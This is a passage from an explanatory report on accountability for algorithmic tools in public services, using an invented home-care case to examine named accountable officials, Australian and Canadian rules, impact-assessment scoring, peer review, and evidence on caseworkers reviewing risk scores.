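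On this view, AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. Kiener describes a car whose software speeds up after mistaking a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres with poor grip on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both the engineer and the owner owe an answer for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger duty to give it. By the same reasoning, the caseworker, the supervisor, the programme head and the supplier all owe Keane an answer. But each of them can wait for the others to reply, so she may get no answer, or only an expression of regret from each. That risk is a good practical reason to name one person who must reply, as long as the others have to tell that person what they did.

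The new agency head is a harder case because she contributed almost nothing to the result. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they take responsibility, either before or after the harm. He rejects a bolder proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A commander who is at fault already deserves blame, and a declaration cannot make blame appropriate for one who is not. An agency head can therefore sign a document that obliges her to explain Keane's level, but signing it cannot make her deserve blame for that level.

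### The agency as a responsible group

Courts often treat an organisation as a single actor for convenience, but some philosophers, including Philip Pettit and Christian List, think a group can be responsible in its own right. One reason is that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a panel of three should adopt the care tool only if it is accurate and staff can check its results. Ann thinks both are true. Bob thinks the tool is accurate but staff can't check it. Carla thinks staff can check it but it is inaccurate. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the agency adopts the tool, although Bob and Carla think it should not. Each member may have voted carefully, so if adopting the tool was a mistake, the fault seems to lie in how the agency makes decisions.

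Group responsibility works best for repairing harm, because an agency has a budget, outlasts its officials, and can reopen every file that contains the same error. Punishing an agency is less satisfactory, because a fine would come out of public money, possibly from the care budget. Individuals can also hide behind the agency; Keane's programme head, for example, would probably be relieved if an ombudsman's report criticised only "the agency".

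### Punishing the wrong person

John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where nobody seems to deserve punishment for a harm but people, such as the victim's family, still want somebody punished. In Kneer and Christen's account, his argument adds a psychological claim to the responsibility gap, which is that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody morally responsible and punish them. If no suitable person exists, they may choose an unsuitable one, or a manufacturer may encourage them to blame the robot. Danaher also fears that people who repeatedly fail to get retribution may lose trust in the rule of law. Kneer and Christen point out that misplaced blame can fall on people who took every precaution and can also let careless people escape.

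The danger exists even where there is no real responsibility gap. Keane's programme head deserves blame, but her daughter has never heard of him. If the agency had printed the caseworker's name on the letter as the "responsible officer", it would have given official support to the understandable mistake of blaming the caseworker.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish developed her idea of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term describes a person who protects a technological system by absorbing the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed,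 and the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that the design of the systems helped to produce them, while public attention centred on the people at the controls.

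An agency can create a moral crumple zone by adding responsibility for a tool to a junior official's job description. This takes almost no effort and does not change the tool. The public may not object. In an experiment reported in *In the loop, out of sync*, participants read about a hospital triage tool that wrongly gave a patient low priority. When the tool failed to meet certain standards of human control, they blamed the IT staff and the hospital board more, but they did not blame the nurse who operated it any less.

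Schmitz and Bryson propose a test that would rule out such an appointment. They argue that the people who answer for AI-aided decisions must have both discretion and something to lose if they are punished. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no discretion. The supplier's engineers may have made many of the important choices without risking much themselves. An agency that forbids a caseworker to change a level and then blames her for it fails this test. It also breaks the bargain that Weber described, because it takes away her discretion without protecting her from blame.

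### When it is fair to make someone answer

These arguments suggest four conditions for fairly making a single official answerable for a whole system. One is that she should accept the role knowing what it involves and with a real chance to refuse it. An assessor who finds a new duty in her job description, and could avoid it only by resigning, has hardly accepted it.

She also needs the authority to change the system or stop its use, since her authority should match her responsibility. If Keane's caseworker had been free to correct individual levels, she could fairly have answered for Keane's level, but not for the questionnaire that produced everyone else's.

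Authority is of little use without information such as test results, complaints and review outcomes. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control requires at least one person who understands a system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. Keane's programme head was well placed to be that person.

The last condition is having enough time and resources to use the information and authority. Spending ten minutes on each of forty files would take Keane's supervisor six hours and forty minutes, which is most of a working day. An official who is allowed to switch off a tool but has no other way of assessing the next day's applicants can't realistically switch it off.

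If one of these conditions fails, punishing an official usually becomes unfair before requiring her to answer for the decision does. Punishment requires fault, but an official with no power over a system can still give an honest account of her part in a decision. Repair depends even less on the official, because Keane needs the right number of hours whoever was at fault. Königs suggests that it may sometimes be fair to make blameless people pay for damage they have caused. That is much easier to accept for an agency than for a caseworker on a modest salary. The table applies this reasoning to each condition.

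| What the official lacks | Answering | Repairing | Being punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the role | Only for her own work | The agency must do it | Only for carelessness in her own work |
| Authority to change or stop the system | For her own work, and for whether she reported the problem | The agency must do it, through someone with the authority | Only for failing to report a problem she noticed |
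| Information | For the system, including why she did not know | The agency must do it; she can help once she knows | Only if she ignored warnings or failed to ask obvious questions |
| Time and resources | For the system, including whether she asked for more | The agency must do it, and may need extra staff | Only if she concealed the shortage or neglected what she had time to do |

A lack of time or authority may excuse an official, but whoever left her without it should have to explain why. Somebody decided, for example, that Keane's supervisor would have forty files to clear. Responsibility may lie as high up as the minister who set the budget, or nobody may be at fault. Suppose the agency had tested the tool on people with Parkinson's and given staff the time and power to correct its results, but had still set Keane's level too low because her condition varied in a way no one could have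 foreseen. The programme head might meet all four conditions and still not deserve punishment. He would owe Keane an explanation, and the agency would owe her more hours of help.

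## Named officials and what they must sign

Australia and Canada both require national agencies to decide who is accountable for an AI system before it affects anyone. An Australian agency must name an official for each use of AI that the national policy covers. In Canada, the senior manager who runs a programme must complete and publish a risk assessment before the system is put into use. Naming an official is fair only if that person has accepted the role and has the authority, information and time to carry it out. Both countries leave much of that to the agencies.

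### Australia's two roles

The current version of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most national departments and agencies. The main addition to the 2024 version was a set of duties for each use of AI, including naming someone who answers for it (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* gives the details and creates two roles.

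An accountable official is responsible for how the whole agency applies the policy. This person reports high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), responds to its requests for information, takes part in cross-government meetings and keeps up with changes in the rules. An agency must send the DTA the official's contact details and update them when someone else takes over the role. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the official have enough authority and influence to get the policy implemented.

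An accountable use case owner is responsible for one use of AI, such as Ruth Keane's home-care tool. The owner must enter the use in the agency's register, carry out an impact assessment (a written appraisal of the risks), monitor the system and revise the assessment when necessary. Extra duties apply if the assessment rates the use as inherently high-risk.

The register has to contain at least the following:

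- the name, reference number and description of the use
- the type of AI, the stage it has reached, the area of government and the way staff use it
- how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI
- the owner's name and email address
- the reason why the policy applies
- the inherent and residual risk ratings, and the date of the latest assessment
- for high-risk uses, the dates of the last review and the next one

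An entry for Keane's tool would give an auditor a named person to call, which her family did not have. But it would not have to include the supplier's warning about changeable conditions, how often reviews overturn the tool's results, or the names of previous owners. If the programme head who chose the questionnaire had since moved to another department, the register might list only his successor. An agency could easily fix this by keeping old entries and recording who approved each change.

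The agency must share its register with the DTA every six months. High-risk uses also require a separate notice, which should describe the type of AI, its purpose, how the agency reached the risk rating and any sensitivities. The standard states explicitly that the notice is meant to help government see where the risks are and manage them, not to stop an agency from going ahead, so it is not an application for permission.

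This arrangement only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The DTA can ask the accountable official questions, and the official must respond, but the standard gives the DTA no power to judge a particular use or impose a penalty. It also doesn't require agencies to publish the register, so Keane's daughter could not look up the owner's name. An owner who assesses and monitors the home-care tool on schedule complies with the standard even if the tool keeps giving people with Parkinson's too few hours. Any consequences for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as an ombudsman or a court.

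### Splitting, sharing and delegating

The standard gives agencies a great deal of freedom in filling both roles. An agency can name an individual or the chair of a committee as its accountable official, or divide the duties among several executives. It can split a use case owner's accountability between a business area and a technology area, and change the arrangement as the system ages. The standard recommends that agencies consider sharing accountability with their technology staff. Use case owners can delegate their actions to other suitable employees.

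Sharing the role makes sense because one official may not know enough to do it alone. Keane's programme head knows what home care is for, but he may not be able to tell whether a software update has changed the results. A technology director could, but might not know that Parkinson's symptoms vary over the day. A small agency may have nobody who understands both the care and the software. Sharing the role also means the system still has an owner when one official resigns or goes on leave.

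However, sharing ownership can recreate the problem of many hands, this time with official approval. Suppose the technology director had received the supplier's report, checked the overall error rate and filed it, while the programme head assumed that anything important in a technical report would reach him. Each would have done roughly what might be expected of a co-owner, but neither would have asked whether the questionnaire should cover nights. If an ombudsman questioned them separately, each could give a reasonable account of why the other should have noticed the omission.

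Dividing responsibility by task is much safer than having officials share all of it. If the programme head answers for the questionnaire and the technology director answers for the software, each knows what to check, and an outsider can tell whom to ask. Someone must also answer for anything neither of them covers, and it should be the person who can stop the programme from using the tool. The standard doesn't require an agency to give anyone this responsibility.

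The standard says that owners can delegate their actions, and the natural reading is that they remain accountable. An owner may ask an analyst to write the impact assessment and still have to defend it. Delegation only works if the owner reads what the analyst writes. An agency could ask owners to sign a short statement in their own words about what could go wrong and who would suffer. Writing it would take perhaps an hour and would be hard without having read the assessment.

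### Canada's assistant deputy minister

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, defines its scope by the decision rather than the technology. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even if an officer signs the decision and the system only gives that officer a score or summarises a client's information. They also cover simple rule-based systems that replace or assist judgement.

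The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but the provinces run most welfare services, so a tool like Keane's would probably be outside it. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and to older ones that they have significantly changed. It excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria set by law. This exclusion is sensible for an age limit but riskier for anything more complicated, because a department can treat a contestable method as simple arithmetic. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used a simple averaging calculation to raise unlawful welfare debts.

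The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk under Canadian rules, states that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the aims of the amendments included strengthening senior-level accountability and improving testing and monitoring.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible by default. This official, a senior civil servant and not a politician, must complete and publish the impact assessment, arrange tests for bias, monitor results, train staff, tell clients about the system, explain decisions and make sure that people can intervene. The deputy head, the department's top civil servant, can name somebody else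 instead.

Before the 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed tightening these duties. It suggested that any substitute be a senior official, and that the assistant deputy minister approve the assessment before publication and sign a report confirming that the system complied with the directive. It also suggested that the department record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system. Under current guidance, departments must approve, review and update their assessments.

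The default is the best feature of the Canadian design. The person accountable for the system already runs the programme that uses it, and so has a budget and some power to change how staff work. An Australian agency could choose such a person, but it could also choose a technology executive with no say over the questionnaire. Canada's assessment form also has a field for the assistant deputy minister's name, and departments have to publish the results, so a claimant who finds the right assessment should be able to see who is responsible.

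### How a score becomes a level

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, with 55 for the data, 52 for the effects on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The precaution questions carry up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting the people affected, checking data quality and protecting privacy.

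A department that scores less than 80 percent on precautions keeps its full risk score. If it reaches 80 percent, it can deduct 15 percent from the risk score:

- final score = risk score, if precautions earn less than 80 percent of 77 points
- final score = 0.85 × risk score, if they earn 80 percent or more

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. In the table, the score bands and peer review rules come from current guidance, and the other columns follow the 2023 text.

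| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Staff training | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | None | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | Written documentation | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
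| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose that Keane's tool were subject to the directive and got 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent. It would be at level III, so the deputy head would have to approve it and a person would have to make each final decision. If the department also earned 62 of the 77 points for precautions, just over the threshold, the deduction would reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45 percent. The tool would then be at level II, where it would not need the deputy head's approval and could set people's hours on its own.

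The deduction usefully gives departments a reason to take precautions. But good privacy protection and data checks can also remove the requirement for a human decision, which is odd because neither would necessarily reveal that the questionnaire ignores nights. Precautions make harm less likely, but they don't make a broken hip any less serious. It would be safer to let the deduction reduce the paperwork and to use the full risk score to determine who approves the system and whether a person must make the decision.

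The rule for missing answers is harder to defend. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for precautions, since an unknown precaution earns no points, but lenient for risks. If the department didn't know the answers to risk questions that would have added six points, its score would fall from 90 to 84, just under 50 percent, and the tool would drop to level II even if it had taken no precautions. A department that investigates its system thoroughly can therefore face stricter requirements than one that doesn't.

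The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the Canadian process, warns that scores from such tools can create risks if people make mistakes or misread them. A score looks more exact than the judgements behind it, so the assistant deputy minister should at least see which answers determined the level and how close the score was to the next band.

Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that it describes the system they built. They must also update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. This is fairer to the official who signs, because an assistant deputy minister who approved a tool for light household help has not approved its use for people who need care at night.

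### What peer review adds

An official who answers for a system usually depends on what the project team tells her. Peer review gives her a second opinion before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends allowing one to three months for it. Under the guide, reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, and their expertise should cover both technology and ethics. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including earlier work on the system and any payment for the review.

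The reviewers start by checking the answers in the impact assessment. If they find a discrepancy that calls for an update, they should stop until the department has dealt with it, because the wrong impact level would lead to the wrong requirements. This check is probably the best protection against scoring unknown answers generously. The reviewers then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security, governance and the department's readiness to use the system, but they don't have to reproduce the system's results.

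The project lead drafts a response to the final report, and the assistant deputy minister receives both before deciding whether to launch the system. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary. It can reject a recommendation but should give reasons, according to the guide.

If Keane's tool had gone through this process, a competent reviewer would have asked for the supplier's test report and might well have put its warning in the summary. The programme head could still have gone ahead, but he could not have said later that the warning was buried in an appendix. The main weakness is that the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. A reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to describe a serious problem as a minor one. Level IV systems need at least two independent reports, which makes it harder to understate a problem, but most care and benefit tools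 would probably score below that level.

### What agencies actually disclose

Most evidence on compliance is about documents, because researchers can see those. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. It recorded what each entry disclosed and coded the descriptions for missing information about staff, procedures and uncertainty.

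About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees, yet the entries rarely explained how those employees learned to interpret the results or notice failures. About 24 percent of entries did not specify what data the system used. Many entries that described error-prone work such as classification mentioned no limitations. One system at the department that runs unemployment insurance identifies claims whose result would not change if they were recalculated. A claimant could lose money if the system wrongly included their claim, so it would help to know who checks the system's results.

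The register fields that Das and colleagues list include the department, the developer and the supplier, but not a responsible official. So it is easier to learn that Microsoft provides 46 of the systems than to learn who in government is responsible for any of them. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments in the register, and cite a separate count in which only 4 percent of 303 automated tools had a public one.

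That 4 percent does not measure how well departments followed the directive. Many tools need no assessment, because they don't affect decisions about clients, predate the directive or belong to an exempt body. The register was also an early version that the government had compiled from existing records, and Das and colleagues studied its entries, not what officials did in practice. Still, an outsider can't tell a tool that needed no assessment from one whose department failed to do it. Two more fields in the register would largely fix this: one for the responsible official, and one for the assessment or the reason none was needed.

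A system can also be hard to find because of its name. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process visa applications, in the register, though they say it may be there under another name. Yet nearly half of the published assessments concerned the department's systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Canadian officials told the forum that technology departments had often carried out the early assessments alone, and that quality improved when lawyers and programme specialists joined in.

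Australia's newer duties have had less time to produce evidence, but an older one has required agencies since February 2025 to publish a statement about how they use AI. A year later, the Canberra news site Region (2026) reported that many agencies had made their statements hard to find and that very few provided the clear, direct link that the DTA recommends. If agencies handle public statements this carelessly, the registers that only officials see may also be poor.

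Even a careful official could sign an assessment in good faith without knowing whether the system was acceptable. Haitsma (2025), in *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling*, used documents and interviews to study how two Dutch social security agencies handled the risk that their profiling systems would discriminate. European law, including the EU's AI Act, requires the agencies to identify and reduce this risk but gives them little guidance on how. They struggled with technical complexity, scientific uncertainty and ambiguity about what the law and society regard as discrimination.

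Haitsma recommends that agencies apply the same risk governance to simple selection rules as to trained models, involve scientists and clients, and learn from other agencies. Including simple rules seems particularly important because a fixed scoring formula might not fit any of the technology types in Australia's register (generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision). Keane's six hours would affect her in the same way whether a formula or a trained model set them.

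### Officials who already have to answer

Governments had ways to hold senior officials accountable long before they used AI. Some of these give the responsible official more power than the new AI roles do.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. For high-impact uses, which include many decisions about government benefits, an agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Someone must also sign to accept the risk. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

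A signed waiver is valuable evidence because it shows who knew that a safeguard was missing and why they went ahead without it. But the chief AI officer is also supposed to promote the use of AI, and may be reluctant to stop a project they have spent a year encouraging. Australia's accountable officials have a milder version of the same conflict, since their role under the standard includes balancing risk management against innovation. The memo also does not directly bind state and county agencies, which carry out most American child protection work, so a family in Douglas County could not rely on it.

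In Britain, the top civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, normally acts as its accounting officer and answers personally to parliament for how the department spends public money. MPs can question permanent secretaries in public and criticise them by name. This role does not come from AI policy, but it could require the permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions to explain the department's test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review.

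How much this achieves depends on what the MPs know to ask. Suppose the model selects 1,000 claims and staff find mistakes in 300 of them. If staff would have found mistakes in 280 out of 1,000 claims chosen at random, the model has contributed very little. MPs would also need to know who the other 700 claimants were, whether some groups were selected more often, and whether anyone's payments stopped during the review. A permanent secretary can supply these figures only if somebody designed the test to produce them, for example by including a random sample.

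The accounting officer also has a protection that AI owners lack. If the permanent secretary considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, they can ask for a written direction. The minister can still insist, but then answers for the choice. A use case owner could have a similar protection. If Keane's programme head had been told to launch the tool despite the supplier's warning, he could have objected in writing and asked the agency head to sign the decision instead. The agency would then have known, before anybody was hurt, that its own expert had refused to sign off on the tool.

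The strictest comparison is Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. A regulator has to approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers therefore have a strong reason to keep records of the questions they asked and the answers they received.

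One case closely resembles the problem of bought AI. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and ran, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. His job included checking on the supplier, and he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed the outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

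The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is encouraging but not strong. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' conduct. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group of banks without the regime. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that the threat of them deters misconduct, or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done.

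Copying the regime into social services would need some care. A bank executive can negotiate a salary that reflects the risk and can usually spend more on testing if necessary, but a programme head in a welfare agency works within a budget that a minister sets. Personal fines could deter good candidates from the job or lead programme heads to refuse every new tool, including ones that would help claimants. The written statement of responsibilities has fewer drawbacks, and an agency can adopt it without new legislation.

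### Five faults in one care tool

A statement of responsibilities for a care tool has to be more specific than "answers for the system", because tools fail in different ways and no single official below the agency head can correct every failure. The table lists five faults in an invented tool much like Keane's and gives each fault one owner.

| Fault | Example | Owner | Power the owner needs | Evidence that would show the fault |
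|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The caseworker records that a client can wash alone, but he can't | Assessment manager | Order a new visit; change the length and time of visits | A second caseworker repeats a random sample of visits and gets different answers |
| Poor model fit | The tool gives too few hours to people whose condition varies over the day | Programme head | Change the questionnaire; take a group of clients out of the tool; suspend it | Reviews raise the level far more often for these clients than for others |
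| Unlawful rule | The tool cuts hours for anyone who lives with a relative, which the law does not allow | Agency head | Stop applying the rule everywhere at once; reopen old cases | A lawyer compares each coded rule with the statute; a tribunal rejects a decision |
| Reviewer passes a plain error | The supervisor approves a low level although the notes mention two falls | Head of operations | Limit the number of files per day; require reviewers to open the notes; send files back | Logs show that the notes stayed closed; reviewers miss errors planted in test files |
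| Unannounced supplier update | New software gives lower levels for the same answers | Head of technology | Block an update; restore the old version | Stored test cases give different results from the day before |

In two rows, the owner is not the person who makes the mistake. The assessment manager owns the caseworker's wrong answer because the manager decides whether a visit lasts 45 minutes or 90 and whether anyone ever repeats it. The head of operations owns the obvious error that the supervisor approves, having given her forty files. The caseworker and the supervisor still have to explain their own work. If the supervisor had five files and ignored the notes to go home early, the head of operations could reasonably show that the conditions were good and that the failure was the supervisor's.

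The agency head is accountable for an unlawful rule because stopping it may affect the budget and embarrass the minister. The agency's lawyer can say that a rule is illegal but usually can't stop its use. Finding an unlawful rule also requires different evidence from an error-rate test, because a tool can apply such a rule with perfect accuracy.

A software update is the easiest change to detect. The head of technology can keep 200 old assessments and run them through the tool every night. If all 200 gave the expected level on Monday and 14 come out lower on Tuesday, something has changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced an update. Canada's rules require a new impact assessment when a system's analytical capabilities are upgraded, but not for routine maintenance or minor retraining. The agency should decide which kind of update it has received, because the supplier may describe even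 a major upgrade as maintenance.

Suppose Peter Osei, who is 78 and has severe arthritis, drops from level 5 to level 3 at his yearly reassessment, although his doctor says he is no better. The head of technology starts by running this year's answers through last year's version of the software. If the old version gives level 5, the update caused the drop. If both versions give level 3, a different caseworker visits him. If her answers lead to level 5, the original input was wrong.

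If her answers match the first set, the programme head looks at similar clients. If reviews raised the level for 30 out of 100 people with severe arthritis, compared with 6 out of 100 clients overall, that would strongly suggest poor fit. Meanwhile, the agency's lawyer checks whether a coded rule cut Osei's hours because he lives with his daughter. Whichever fault caused it, an unexplained fall of two levels should have made the supervisor, as the reviewer, look at the file, and the log will show whether she did.

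A case may involve more than one fault, and some cases will not fit clearly into one row. In Keane's case, the assessment manager could say that the input was correct and that the gap in the questionnaire was the programme head's responsibility. Two managers could argue over a case like this for weeks while the client waits. The agency can prevent that by making the programme head responsible for every unclear case until someone else accepts it in writing.

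The same official should send Osei the reply. It should be one letter, with a name and a telephone number, that tells him what went wrong and how many hours he will get. Separate letters from five managers, each explaining that the tests in their own area were satisfactory, would not tell him this. The programme head can write the letter only if the other four managers have to provide their evidence by a fixed date, so their statements of responsibilities should include that duty too.

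## Review by a caseworker before the decision

Ruth Keane's supervisor approved level 3 without opening the notes. Agencies that use AI often promise that a person checks its results, but this is worth little if reviewers approve them without reading the notes. A reviewer should contribute something the software can't. Most often this is information the software does not use, such as the falls recorded in Keane's notes. A reviewer may also recognise a situation the designers never considered, or notice a result that makes no sense, such as a level that halves within a year for someone whose illness only gets worse.

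A caseworker reviewing an AI system's output has to look at other evidence, form her own view, and choose that view over the output only when it is better. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept output that other evidence contradicts, or never look for other evidence. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject output that was right.

Most of the good evidence on reviewers compares people who have a tool's score with people who don't. The obvious test would compare the decisions of a person using the tool with those of the tool alone, but this is rarely possible in child protection because an agency can't let software decide by itself which families to investigate.

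### Teams with a risk score

In Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the risk score, from 1 to 20, and others to work without it. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They looked up the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and reached an initial view. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching that view.

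By that stage the score rarely changed anything. If it matched the team's view, someone said so and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found nobody who questioned a score that agreed with them. Teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range, because an 8 or a 12 didn't help them decide whether to investigate. If a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. High scores changed only two decisions, one about a child with unexplained cuts who scored 16 and the other about a child in an alleged sexual abuse case who scored 20.

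Some of the teams' reasons for discounting a score were good. The model used old records and nothing from the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Other reasons were mistaken, often because caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record affected the score, although it did not in this county. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

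Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. A tool that almost never changes a decision can't protect many children, so this independence isn't necessarily healthy. A team that questions only the scores it dislikes will also miss any mistake it shares with the model. However, the county had only just introduced the tool, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them.

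The recordings came from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. Eiermann and colleagues, a group that includes all three, found that teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to order an investigation when it was high. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that the score slightly shortened discussions, but that the trial had too little statistical power to detect any effect on what later happened to the children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which also assigned the score by team and day, so a team without the score could review a family's first report and a team with it could review the second.

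Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in another Colorado county by randomising households, so that each child stayed in the same group throughout. Their trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, ending in March 2022, and used a similar score from the same research centre. Teams with access to the score could choose whether to look at it, and they looked in at least 73 percent of cases. Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

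The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Judging by their notes, they seem to have paid more attention to information outside the model, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

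The result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The main outcome, an index of six hospital measures, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They also estimated that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. This comparison matters most for human review, but it comes from a simulation because the trial could not include a group without human judgement.

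The two counties also differed in when teams saw the score. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had reached a view, and people tend to defend a view they have just stated. In the other county, someone read out the allegation, a team member opened the score, and the team then discussed the case. The timing might explain why the score was more useful there, but the counties differed in many other ways. The risk of showing the score early is that it may influence everything the team says afterwards. An agency could test both orders cheaply on its own cases.

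Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries would be, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting, whether or not the removal was right.

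Both trials randomised access to a score, but neither compared ways of reviewing, such as ten minutes a file against twenty, or one reviewer against a group. They are good evidence that child protection staff can use a score well, but much weaker evidence about which review rules would lead staff elsewhere to do the same.

### When the output is wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child abuse hotline in 2016, and a technical fault later caused the system to show call screeners some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, presumably because they had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

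*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, found that newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Following a score closely is not necessarily a mistake, but an agency with high staff turnover will eventually have few reviewers who learned to judge a report without one. These findings come from an early generation of tools, and the loss of this experience is probably a greater worry now.

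*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested automation bias with an invented task. Dutch participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score out of 10 for expected performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

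People did not appear to trust the algorithm more than the experts, since those in the algorithm group did not dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often. In two samples of the public, 1,509 people in all, about 11 percent of each group dismissed the teacher. Among 1,345 civil servants, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm, compared with 8.6 percent who followed the consultants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second public sample, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for about half the participants. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3 percent of the time when her surname was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and the difference was no larger when the score came from an algorithm.

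The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often (5.0 percent versus 8.3 percent). They took part in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. If so, officials may become less cautious as their memories of the scandal fade.

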